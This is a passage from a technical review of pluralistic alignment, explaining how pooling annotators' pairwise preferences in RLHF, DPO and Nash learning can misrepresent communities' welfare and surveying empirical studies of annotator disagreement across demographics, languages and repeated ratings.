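If no shared model can give every community its first choice, a developer might aim for the highest average welfare instead. Pooled comparisons can miss that target too. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 0.1 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, and the other 40% prefer B by 1.0. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and a reward model ranks it first. But average utility favours B by

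$$0.4 \times 1.0 - 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

The sum is meaningful only if one person's 0.1 can be weighed against another person's 1.0. For anyone who rejects that comparison, there is no average welfare to maximise, so the problem doesn't arise.

When people choose inconsistently, their choices reveal something about how much they care. Suppose each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, so that the chance of picking A is $\sigma\big(\beta(u(A)-u(B))\big)$. Choices follow utility more closely when the inverse temperature $\beta$ is higher. At $\beta = 5$, people who prefer B by 1.0 pick it 99.3% of the time, while people who prefer A by 0.1 pick it 62% of the time. A wins 38% of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model correctly ranks B first. A wins a majority only when $\beta$ exceeds 16.

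This works only if everyone has the same $\beta$. Otherwise, a careful annotator with a mild preference can look just like a careless one with a strong preference. Most of the results below assume a common $\beta$.

### When Borda scores match average utility

The *hidden context* that a reward model never receives can include the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, or a lapse of judgment. An idealised reward model ranks answers by Borda score, which doesn't always give the same order as average utility.

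Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by their average utility if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer. This means that the differences between each person's utility for an answer and that answer's average behave like independent draws from a single well-behaved distribution shared by all answers. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because opinion about the grant is lopsided, with many people slightly against hearing about it and a few strongly in favour.

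The reward model can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. In the earlier colour example, suppose the two people who rank red first give red 1, green 0.5 and blue 0, and the other three give blue 1, red 0.1 and green 0. Blue then averages 0.60, red 0.46 and green 0.20. In each pair, the majority prefers the colour with the higher average, but red has the highest Borda score.

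This is because Borda replaces each person's utility for an answer with a percentile, the share of answers that the person likes less. Red's percentile would be the same whether those three people gave it a utility of 0.1 or 0.9. Extreme preferences therefore usually count for less than they would in an average of utilities. That hurts low-income students in the grant example, but it can also be a protection, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

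Survey data suggest that Borda and average utility can rank options differently on ordinary questions. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Borda ranked the third of the four options first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. Average utility favoured the fourth, "not at all likely". Pew didn't ask how strongly people felt, so the utilities came from a model fitted to the answers. The researchers also picked this question as an illustration.

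A developer can look for signs of hidden context by training a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer, a method Siththaranjan and colleagues call distributional preference learning. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset that combines judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. In one version of the method, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness data, and 53% when it was trained on both. The lower figure for the combined data suggests that something unrecorded was affecting the choices.

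The ranges also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of them. Another version of the new method, which scored each answer by the low end of its range, did so on 13%, but its accuracy in judging helpfulness was two points lower. The method depends on assumptions about how the scores vary, so it is better suited to flagging disagreement than to measuring welfare.

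### Different populations, identical data

A better fitting method can't solve the problem in general, because populations with different preferences can produce exactly the same comparisons. The table describes four populations whose choices follow Bradley–Terry models with $\beta = 5$.

| Population | Pooled share choosing A | A's average lead in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 19.9% prefer A by 1.0, 80.1% prefer B by 0.1 | 50% | +0.12 |
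| 19.9% prefer B by 1.0, 80.1% prefer A by 0.1 | 50% | −0.12 |
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 |
| Half prefer A by 1.0, half prefer B by 1.0 | 50% | 0 |

If each person makes one anonymous comparison, all four datasets look like coin flips, however large they are. On average, A is the better answer in the first population and B is better in the second. The last two populations have the same average welfare, but one contains no disagreement and the other consists of two opposed communities.

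The logistic curve causes the confusion. A preference of 1.0 is ten times as strong as one of 0.1, but it moves the chance of choosing an answer only four times as far from 50%, by 49 points instead of 12. If the chance rose in a straight line with the utility gap, the pooled share would reveal the average gap exactly. Halpern and colleagues explain that any curved relationship allows two populations to have the same win rates but different welfare.

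A model can therefore fit the pool well and each community badly. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) simulates two subgroups with opposing preferences over five attributes of an answer. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pool gave every attribute a weight near zero, in effect treating everyone as indifferent. Its predictions were typically off by about 9 percentage points for the pool and 25 for a subgroup (the square roots of its mean squared errors, which were 0.008 for the pool and 0.06 to 0.07 within the subgroups). In a second simulation, the ratio of subgroup error to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the subgroups' preferences moved apart.

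The paper asks researchers who work on pluralistic alignment to report four things:

- which subgroups supplied the data
- what the method infers about preferences within each subgroup
- how much the data leave undetermined
- how far the results depend on the assumed mix of subgroups

The first two are hard to report for datasets without community labels. The simulation tests only one shared set of weights, so it doesn't show that a method that looks for separate groups would fail. The last two rows of the table are stronger evidence, since no method could use one anonymous comparison per person to tell those populations apart.

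### How much welfare can a method lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by *distortion*. They compare the learned policy with the best policy a developer could have trained if everyone's utilities were known, and take the worst case over all populations:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{W(\pi_{\text{best}})}{W(\pi_{\text{learned}})}$$

Here $W$ is welfare, with utilities between 0 and 1. A distortion of 1 means no welfare is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people may get only half the welfare they could have had. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and a common $\beta$.

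If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta) - 1/2} \;=\; \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

The fraction on the left shows where the loss comes from. The numerator is how far a utility gap of 1 would move the choice probability if the logistic curve stayed as steep as it is at zero, and the denominator is how far the gap actually moves it. At $\beta = 5$, the numerator is 1.25 and the denominator is 0.49, so strong preferences can count for only about 40% as much per unit of utility as weak ones.

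In the worst case, a small minority gives one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while everyone else gives the special answer 0 and every other answer the same tiny utility. With the right group sizes, every pair of answers ties. The special answer's average utility is 2.5 times that of any other, but a method can only guess which answer it is and will usually guess wrong.

Nash learning from human feedback, which produces a maximal lottery when there is no drift penalty, achieves this optimal bound. The proof combines its defining property, that the policy wins at least half the time on average against every permitted rival, with one inequality, which holds for any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1:

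$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u - \big(\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12\big)\,v$$

Let $u$ be a random person's utility for the Nash policy's answer, and $v$ the same person's utility for the highest-welfare policy's answer. The left side averages at least zero because the Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the right side's average is also at least zero. Rearranging that inequality gives the bound. The argument still works when training limits how far the policy can move from the starting model, as long as the same limit applies to every rival policy and to the best policy.

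Without a drift penalty, RLHF always gives the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the optimal distortion. They also prove that for large $\beta$ its distortion is at least about $\beta$, which is twice the optimum.

| $\beta$ | Chance of picking an answer that is better by 1.0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF, no drift penalty |
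|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Nash learning guarantees at least 92% of the achievable welfare at $\beta = 1$, but only 39% at $\beta = 5$. Noisier choices (lower $\beta$) give better guarantees because they show more about how strongly people hold their preferences, though a developer needs more of them to get a reliable estimate.

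### Is RLHF a decent utilitarian method?

A limit on drift can make RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. Their construction can be worked through with $\beta = 10$ and three answers, a, b and c:

| | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person in 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

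Suppose the starting model gives a and b equally often, and c so rarely that the policy can't learn to give it without exceeding the drift limit. The developer should choose a, which is 500 times better than b on average. Suppose also that c appears in the comparisons 25,000 times as often as a or b. Both lose to c almost every time, but b wins 0.025% of its comparisons with c and a wins 0.022%, because the few people who love b choose it so reliably. Comparisons with c are so common that this difference outweighs a's 73% win rate against b. The reward model therefore ranks b above a, and RLHF trains the policy to give b.

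Nash learning avoids the mistake because it compares its policy only with other policies that stay within the drift limit. Those policies almost never give c, so the outcome depends on the comparison between a and b.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the mismatch causes the exponential loss. They study RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps scores within a fixed range. They measure the mismatch by $B$, a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model gives it. For a representative range of penalty strengths, they find that distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\beta B$. If the compared answers come from the starting model itself, distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, the best possible rate.

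The two results are compatible. In the example, c appears in nearly every comparison but the starting model almost never gives it, so $B$ is very large. Oko and colleagues answer, for clipped RLHF, a question Gölz and colleagues had left open, which is what happens when the two distributions match. Their paper's lay summary describes the loss under a mismatch as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The distributions should nearly match if a developer collects comparisons of answers from the model about to be trained. Reusing old comparisons of other models' answers is riskier.

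"Decent" here means close to the best that pooled comparisons allow, which may still be poor. The rate is optimal only up to a constant factor, so Nash learning may keep an advantage even when the distributions match. A good average for the population doesn't guarantee a good result for any particular community, although Brodkey and colleagues prove similar bounds for each group when the policy can answer groups differently.

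### Asking each person more than once

Asking each person to make the same comparison twice can distinguish indifference from real disagreement, which adding more people cannot do. If every member of the four populations above compared A with B twice, indifferent people would repeat their choice half the time, and people with a preference of 1.0 would repeat it 98.7% of the time.

Asking each person to compare A and B twice doesn't distinguish the first population, where A is the better answer, from the second, where B is. In both, 31% of people would choose A twice and 31% would choose B twice. A third comparison does distinguish them, because 23.8% of the first population would choose A all three times, compared with 19.3% of the second.

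Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out the general pattern. If $p$ is a person's chance of choosing A, the utility gap can be written as an infinite sum:

$$u(A) - u(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}$$

The chance of choosing A $k$ times in a row is $p^k$, so three repeats are enough to estimate the first three terms, and the later terms shrink quickly. The number of repeats needed to rank options whose average utilities differ by at least $\Delta$ grows only with $\log(1/\Delta)$. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on that rate without further assumptions. One of their methods draws a random number of repeats for each person and task. In simulations it needed between 1 and 2.24 comparisons on average, though occasionally many more.

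Even that may be hard to collect. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, averaged fewer than three votes per user, and the votes covered whatever those users happened to ask. The theory also requires repeated choices to be independent. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make a mild preference look strong.

Assumptions about how preferences vary can replace some of the repeats. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) uses the earlier model in which answers are points and voters are directions. It assumes that every voter's direction has the same length and that the developer can find pairs of answers that differ in any direction. One comparison per person is then enough to find the answer with the highest average utility. This is consistent with the table because the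 assumptions supply information about intensity that comparisons of a single pair lack.

One comparison per person still can't show how unequally people benefit. Two comparisons per person, on different pairs, identify the whole distribution of voters. For example, if half of people prefer short answers and half prefer formal ones, only a second comparison can show whether the same people prefer both. A developer who knows the distribution could weigh average welfare against inequality.

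The training method has to use this information. Gölz and colleagues prove that extra comparisons don't improve the worst case for any rule that rarely picks an answer that loses every head-to-head vote. Borda and maximal lotteries are two such rules. The answer with the highest average utility can lose every vote if its supporters are few but care a lot.

### Training with known types of annotator

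Shirali and colleagues ask what a developer can do with information about annotators. They group people with similar preferences into types and aim for the highest average reward across types. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model and, in the ideal case, leads to the same policy as RLHF.

Knowing only which comparisons came from the same person already helps. Let $\Delta$ be one person's reward gap between two answers and $\bar\Delta$ the average gap. Standard DPO treats the pooled choice rate as $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$, but a better approximation is

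$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

Researchers can estimate the variance from pairs of choices by the same person, but not from anonymous choices. In a simulation with three types, standard DPO favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average reward.

If every type judges every pair, the cases where all types agree determine the average preference gap exactly. Suppose one type prefers A by 3 and another prefers B by 1, measured in Bradley–Terry scores. Both choose A 25.6% of the time and both choose B 3.5% of the time. The ratio of these percentages is 7.39. Its natural logarithm is 2, the sum of the two gaps ($3 - 1$), and dividing by the two types gives an average gap of 1 in favor of A.

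This method throws away the 71% of cases in which the two types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any direct training loss that reliably finds the best policy must discard every disagreement. The more types there are, the less often they all agree, so the method wastes even more of the data.

They tested it by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, with three simulated types that preferred long, short and medium-length text. Standard DPO correctly ordered pairs of answers by average reward 67.4% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the new loss. But to build the training set, the researchers redrew the three types' choices on each pair until all three agreed, and the comparison doesn't count the labels they discarded.

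Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical approach. They train a reward model for each type of annotator, average the scores and use the averages to relabel the comparisons. This uses all the data, including the disagreements, but the developer has to know each annotator's type and pay to train and store several reward models.

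## How much do communities disagree in real preference data, and what does pooling hide?

Two groups of annotators can disagree about many individual answers and still rank the models that wrote them in the same order. The amount of disagreement a study finds therefore depends on whether it compares the groups' judgments of individual answers or their rankings of models.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) counted how often two groups of annotators gave different verdicts and how often they named opposite winners. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. A group of two often splits, leaving a tie-breaking rule to decide its verdict, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these,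 counting a tie as a verdict, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the researchers who built the benchmark and a group of recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

Yet in both datasets, the two pools ranked the six models identically. A ranking averages over many comparisons, so reversals in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the crowd prefers model X to model Y in 550 of 1,000 comparisons, and the experts reverse 92 of the 1,000 verdicts, 48 against X and 44 in its favour. X's total falls only from 550 to 546. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points.

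Six models are too few to show that rankings are safe from such shifts. One model in MultiPref was 11.1 points away from its nearest neighbour, so nothing was likely to move it. The closest two were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed position 28% of the time. Jha then estimated what the same shifts would do to longer rankings whose models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates:

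| Models in the ranking | Chance that switching pools moves at least one |
|---|---|
| 6 | 28% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 99.97% |

Chance could produce many of the reversals even if experts and crowdworkers had identical preferences. If every annotator had an 82% chance of choosing the same answer, two unanimous pairs of annotators would still choose opposite answers about 9% of the time. That much randomness is plausible, since the two experts on a MultiPref comparison disagreed with each other half the time. Comparing two separate pairs of experts would give a baseline for judging the 9.2%.

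The choice of pool also matters when AI systems replace human annotators. Jha had three open models judge a sample of the comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points.

### Differences by age, politics and language

Studies that recruit people by demographic group also find differences in rankings. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people from 22 groups in the United States and Britain for a project called HUMAINE. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once, on a topic they chose, and then picked a winner. The study covered 28 models and compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank.

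| Groups defined by | Average change in a model's rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. But Americans aged 18 to 34 ranked Mistral's Magistral Medium first. Among people aged 55 and over, Magistral Medium came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. A developer who saw only the pooled ranking would not know that young Americans had a different favourite. The average changes in rank are harder to interpret because many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small difference in preference can move one several places.

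Age mattered less in *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compared models on marketing ideas. Ratings were broadly consistent across age groups from 25 to 64. The youngest and oldest groups appeared to differ more, but each had fewer than 200 evaluations, so the differences could be sampling error. Both studies may be right, since people might agree about advertising slogans but disagree about what makes a good conversation.

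The most dramatic claims concern language. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 decisive votes, covering 52 models and 116 languages, from the chatbot-comparison site Arena (formerly LM Arena). Most of the votes cancelled out, because each vote for one model over another was matched by a vote the other way. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to a single language or language family were far more spread out than scores fitted to all the votes, in some cases by two orders of magnitude. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the apparent noise in the global ranking comes from mixing communities that agree internally but conflict with one another.

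Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A 65–35 split on every pair would cancel 70% of the votes, whether it came from opposed communities or from one population choosing inconsistently. The researchers also included groups with as few as 50 votes and tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. Fitting 52 scores to 50 votes can explain nearly all of those votes and produce very large gaps between the scores, even if the voters have nothing in common. Randomly formed groups produced less spread than language groups, but the comparison is fair only if the random groups were equally small.

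Differences between languages may also reflect the models' abilities rather than the voters' values. Grok-4 ranked among the top five overall but last in the Afro-Asiatic language family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. It may have written worse Arabic. This still matters to a developer choosing one model for everyone, but a model that writes better Arabic would fix the problem, and no other community has reason to oppose that.

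*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided Arena's votes into four larger groups by language. The maximal lottery for the pooled votes always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that choice left a significant performance gap for some languages. A mixture of four models gave the worst-served language group a better guaranteed win rate. The pooled winner was thus a reasonable choice on average but a poor one for particular communities. Either real disagreement or uneven ability across languages would produce this result.

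### When the answers are too alike to reveal a difference

Pooling can hide only the disagreement that the comparisons recorded. If annotators choose between answers that all express the same values, their choices reveal little about whether they would have preferred answers that express different values.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose a favourite from four answers to each. Most prompts tested one of two dimensions that researchers use to compare cultures. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from *survival* values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to *self-expression* values, which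 emphasise personal autonomy. For each prompt, two answers represented opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and one was a default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

In every country, individual averages clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. People therefore disagreed within each country, and a target for "Brazilians" would leave many Brazilians dissatisfied. The models varied much less than the participants. When 21 of them answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores were secular and self-expressive, a combination that included only 41% of the participants' scores.

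This matters because developers usually get candidate answers by sampling several times from such models. A set of four answers contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, religious annotators will choose by length or tone, and a reward model will learn those preferences.

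The mathematics is simple for a linear reward model. A recorded choice changes the weight on feature $j$ in proportion to

$$\big(1-\sigma(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected}))\big)\,\big(x_{\text{chosen},j}-x_{\text{rejected},j}\big)$$

If feature $j$ measures how religious an answer is and both answers are equally secular, the second factor is zero. Such comparisons leave the weight unchanged, however many there are.

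As a simple remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53%. They then tested whether this variety helped models learn a chosen value. An AI judge labelled comparisons according to that value, and the researchers trained Llama models on the labels using several standard methods. The fine-tuned models beat the original model at expressing the value about 70–90% of the time when the candidate answers were deliberately varied, but only about half the time, as they would by chance, when the candidates were ordinary. Varied answers from one model worked better than ordinary answers from 21 models. Because the judge stood in for human annotators, the experiment shows what a model can learn from the candidates, but not how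 much it would learn from real annotators' choices.

The researchers used the new method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English.

### Training on one group's feedback

Differences between annotators affect users only if they carry over into the trained model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for 27,375 ratings in all. About three people rated each answer, and on any one quality their ratings differed for roughly 85% of the answers.

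Some of the differences followed demographic lines. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, which usually describes the odds of a higher rating, so they probably aren't differences in average scores. Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among men and 0.38 among women, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

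Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. In further experiments, they varied the rating scale and how they handled disagreement. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. The table shows the average difference between models trained in the two ways.

| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference (percentage points) |
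|---|---|---|
| Liberal rather than conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +4.9 |
| White rather than Black raters | Emotional awareness | +4.6 |
| Female rather than male raters | Toxicity | −3.5 |
| Five-point rather than binary scale | Toxicity | −4.4 |
| All ratings rather than a majority vote | Toxicity | −8.4 |
| All ratings rather than unanimous ones only | Toxicity | −20.3 |

The choice of raters had a modest effect, about as large as that of the rating scale and smaller than that of the method for handling disagreement. The group effects were also specific to the quality people had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

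Conservative and Black participants gave the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, but models trained on their feedback scored lower. One plausible reason is that feedback from people who already find most answers emotionally aware changes a model less. Another is that GPT-4o-mini scored every model by one standard, which may have been closer to some groups' standards than to others'. The scores therefore don't show whether each group would prefer the model trained on its own feedback. To test that, each group would have to judge all the models.

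The result in the last row of the table is probably due in large part to having less data, since keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of the answers. Averaging is a better comparison for majority voting, because both methods leave at most one label per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity by 22.9 points from the untrained model's level, compared with 15.8 for majority voting and 24.2 for keeping every rating. An average preserves some information about how strongly people felt that a majority vote discards. Even this comparison may not be entirely fair, because three people using a five-point scale sometimes have no majority.

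### Who gets the worst fit?

Standard evaluations can miss a group that a model serves badly, because they weight every comparison equally. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) checked for this by comparing people with different levels of education. They used DPO to train a small Llama model on English data from Community Alignment and on PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from many countries rated chatbot answers. They then measured the *preference margin*, which is the log-probability the trained model gives to the answer a person chose minus the log-probability it gives to the one they rejected. A higher margin means the model has learned more of that person's preference.

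They computed two averages, one that counts each comparison equally and one that counts each education group equally. These can be far apart. Suppose one group supplies 400 comparisons with an average margin of 2 and another supplies 25 with an average of 0. The comparison-weighted average is 1.88, nearly as high as the larger group's, while the group-weighted average is 1. In both real datasets, the groups with the fewest comparisons tended to have margins below both averages.

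That pattern is consistent with pooled training neglecting small groups, but there are other possible explanations. Each test used 425 examples, so the smallest groups' averages rest on very few choices. A group could also have a low margin because its members asked harder questions or chose less consistently. Imai and colleagues' training method lets the strength of preference vary from one comparison to the next. On PRISM, without receiving group labels, it raised the group-weighted average above DPO's and left the comparison-weighted average about the same. This makes it less likely that the groups' choices were too random to learn from.

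Even when a model is told which community it is serving, it often fails to predict what that community wants. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei gave 17 models a written profile of a Reddit community and asked which of about four comments its members had favoured most. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, GPT-4o 39% and the weakest 30%. When the models were asked to predict the full distribution of opinion instead, none identified the most popular option more than 35% of the time.

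GPT-4o did much better at the reverse task, identifying the right community 84% of the time when given a question, a set of comments and their popularity. The question's topic may have made this easier. A question about knitting, for example, narrows down the possible communities even without the votes, and knowing what a community talks about is different from knowing which comments its members will like.

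Accuracy also fell as communities got smaller, which makes profiles riskier to use for the minorities that community-level alignment is supposed to help. More context improved the predictions, and raw conversations worked better than summaries. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest current models may do better.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Everything so far treats a recorded choice as evidence of what someone wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that this is often a mistake. People asked for an opinion usually give one, even if they had none before. They may also construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a slightly different wording can produce a different answer.

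Repeating a question helps separate unstable ratings from differences in values, because a difference between communities can't explain why one person rates the same thing differently. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. Of 683 such pairs of ratings, 136 differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

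In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were, including prompts that meant the same thing but were worded differently. The same person's ratings of two such prompts differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One participant rated two sets of instructions for sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems, giving one a harm rating of 100 and the other 0.

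To find out what kind of instability this was, the researchers then took 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person had given an identical exchange ratings at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by content.

| Classification | Cases | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The exchange gave no real basis for a preference |
| Constructed preference | 14 | Several considerations were reasonable, and a different one may have come to mind each time |
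| Measurement artifact | 4 | The person seems to have misread or misunderstood the task |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The person seems to have had a real view that was still forming |

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of these cases, but that is not their share of all annotations, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings. The researchers also used their own judgment about what people could reasonably have opinions on to sort the cases. Repeating a question can miss some measurement problems. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean kind, both will look consistent, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

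Removing inconsistent annotators can change the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and filtering out the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. But the scale's upper limit could explain part of the pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. Filtering on consistency could then remove people with a more permissive view as well as people who have no view. It is not yet known whether filtering produces better reward models.

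The study also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency. If noise is about equally common in every community, it pushes each community's choices towards 50–50, which makes large communities look more alike than they are. In small samples, it can also create differences that aren't real. A simple check is to split each community's annotators at random into two halves. If the halves differ as much as the communities do, the apparent disagreement between communities may be just noise.

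Some disagreement is hard to attribute to carelessness. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three people. In 43% of the test-set posts with any disagreement, annotators split only between "hateful" and "offensive". The annotators had also highlighted the words that led to their choice. Highlights from people who chose different labels overlapped about as much as highlights from people who chose the same label, and some pairs who disagreed highlighted exactly the same words. If inattention had caused the disagreement, they should have highlighted different words. They seem to have relied on the same evidence but differed on how bad a post must be to count as hateful.

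HateXplain is a classification dataset rather than a preference dataset. It has no demographic information, so the different thresholds could reflect differences between communities or only between individuals.

Forced choices can also exaggerate conflict. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge separately whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority, so picking one winner would have discarded an answer that most judges accepted. For example, either 1957 or 1963 can be a reasonable answer to when Malaysia became independent, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

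The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The result is good evidence that people accept more than one answer, but weak evidence that distinct cultural perspectives explain which ones they accept. Knowing that people accept more than one answer may be enough for a developer looking for a compromise.

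### Has anyone found a full reversal?

No published study appears to document a full reversal in real RLHF data, with every community preferring A to B and the pooled result favouring B. The nearest case is *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), which tested whether training a model to reduce one kind of bias made other kinds worse. The pooled results suggested that it didn't, but separating the test questions by context showed that bias had worsened significantly on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. Pooling hid this effect, but the groups were types of question rather than communities with preferences.

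The lack of examples is weak evidence that reversals are rare, because many datasets couldn't show one. In MultiPref, two experts and two crowdworkers judged every comparison, so both groups count equally throughout and pooling can't reverse a win-rate ranking that they share. In PRISM, as Jha points out, only one person takes part in each conversation, so we can't check whether two communities prefer the same answer. The widely used HH-RLHF dataset doesn't identify its annotators.

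HUMAINE is a better candidate. Petrova and colleagues ran a separate tournament for each demographic group, and an algorithm chose each new pairing to be as informative as possible given the results so far. Different groups may therefore have judged the same models in different proportions, which is one of the conditions for a reversal. A test could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the participants in one way only, such as into three age groups, so that each person belongs to exactly one community.
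2. Fit a plain Bradley–Terry model to each community and another to everyone's comparisons without community labels.
3. List the pairs of models that every community ranks one way and the pooled scores rank the other way.
4. Shuffle the community labels among participants and repeat the analysis many times, to see how many apparent reversals arise by chance.
5. Check whether the remaining reversals also appear in comparisons that played no part in finding them.
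6. Refit the pooled model with weights that give each community the same influence on every pair. If a reversal disappears, uneven exposure caused it. If it persists, the likely cause is that one set of scores cannot fit the communities' merged choices.

The main difficulty would be too little data. Twenty-eight models make 378 pairs, and each of the 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about five to seven per pair. Combining the groups into three age bands would help, but being confident that a 53–47 lead is real takes roughly 1,000 direct comparisons. Reversals are most likely between models that are nearly tied, which are also the hardest to rank reliably within each community. A Bradley–Terry fit can fill in the gaps with indirect comparisons, but it relies on the assumption the test is meant to examine.

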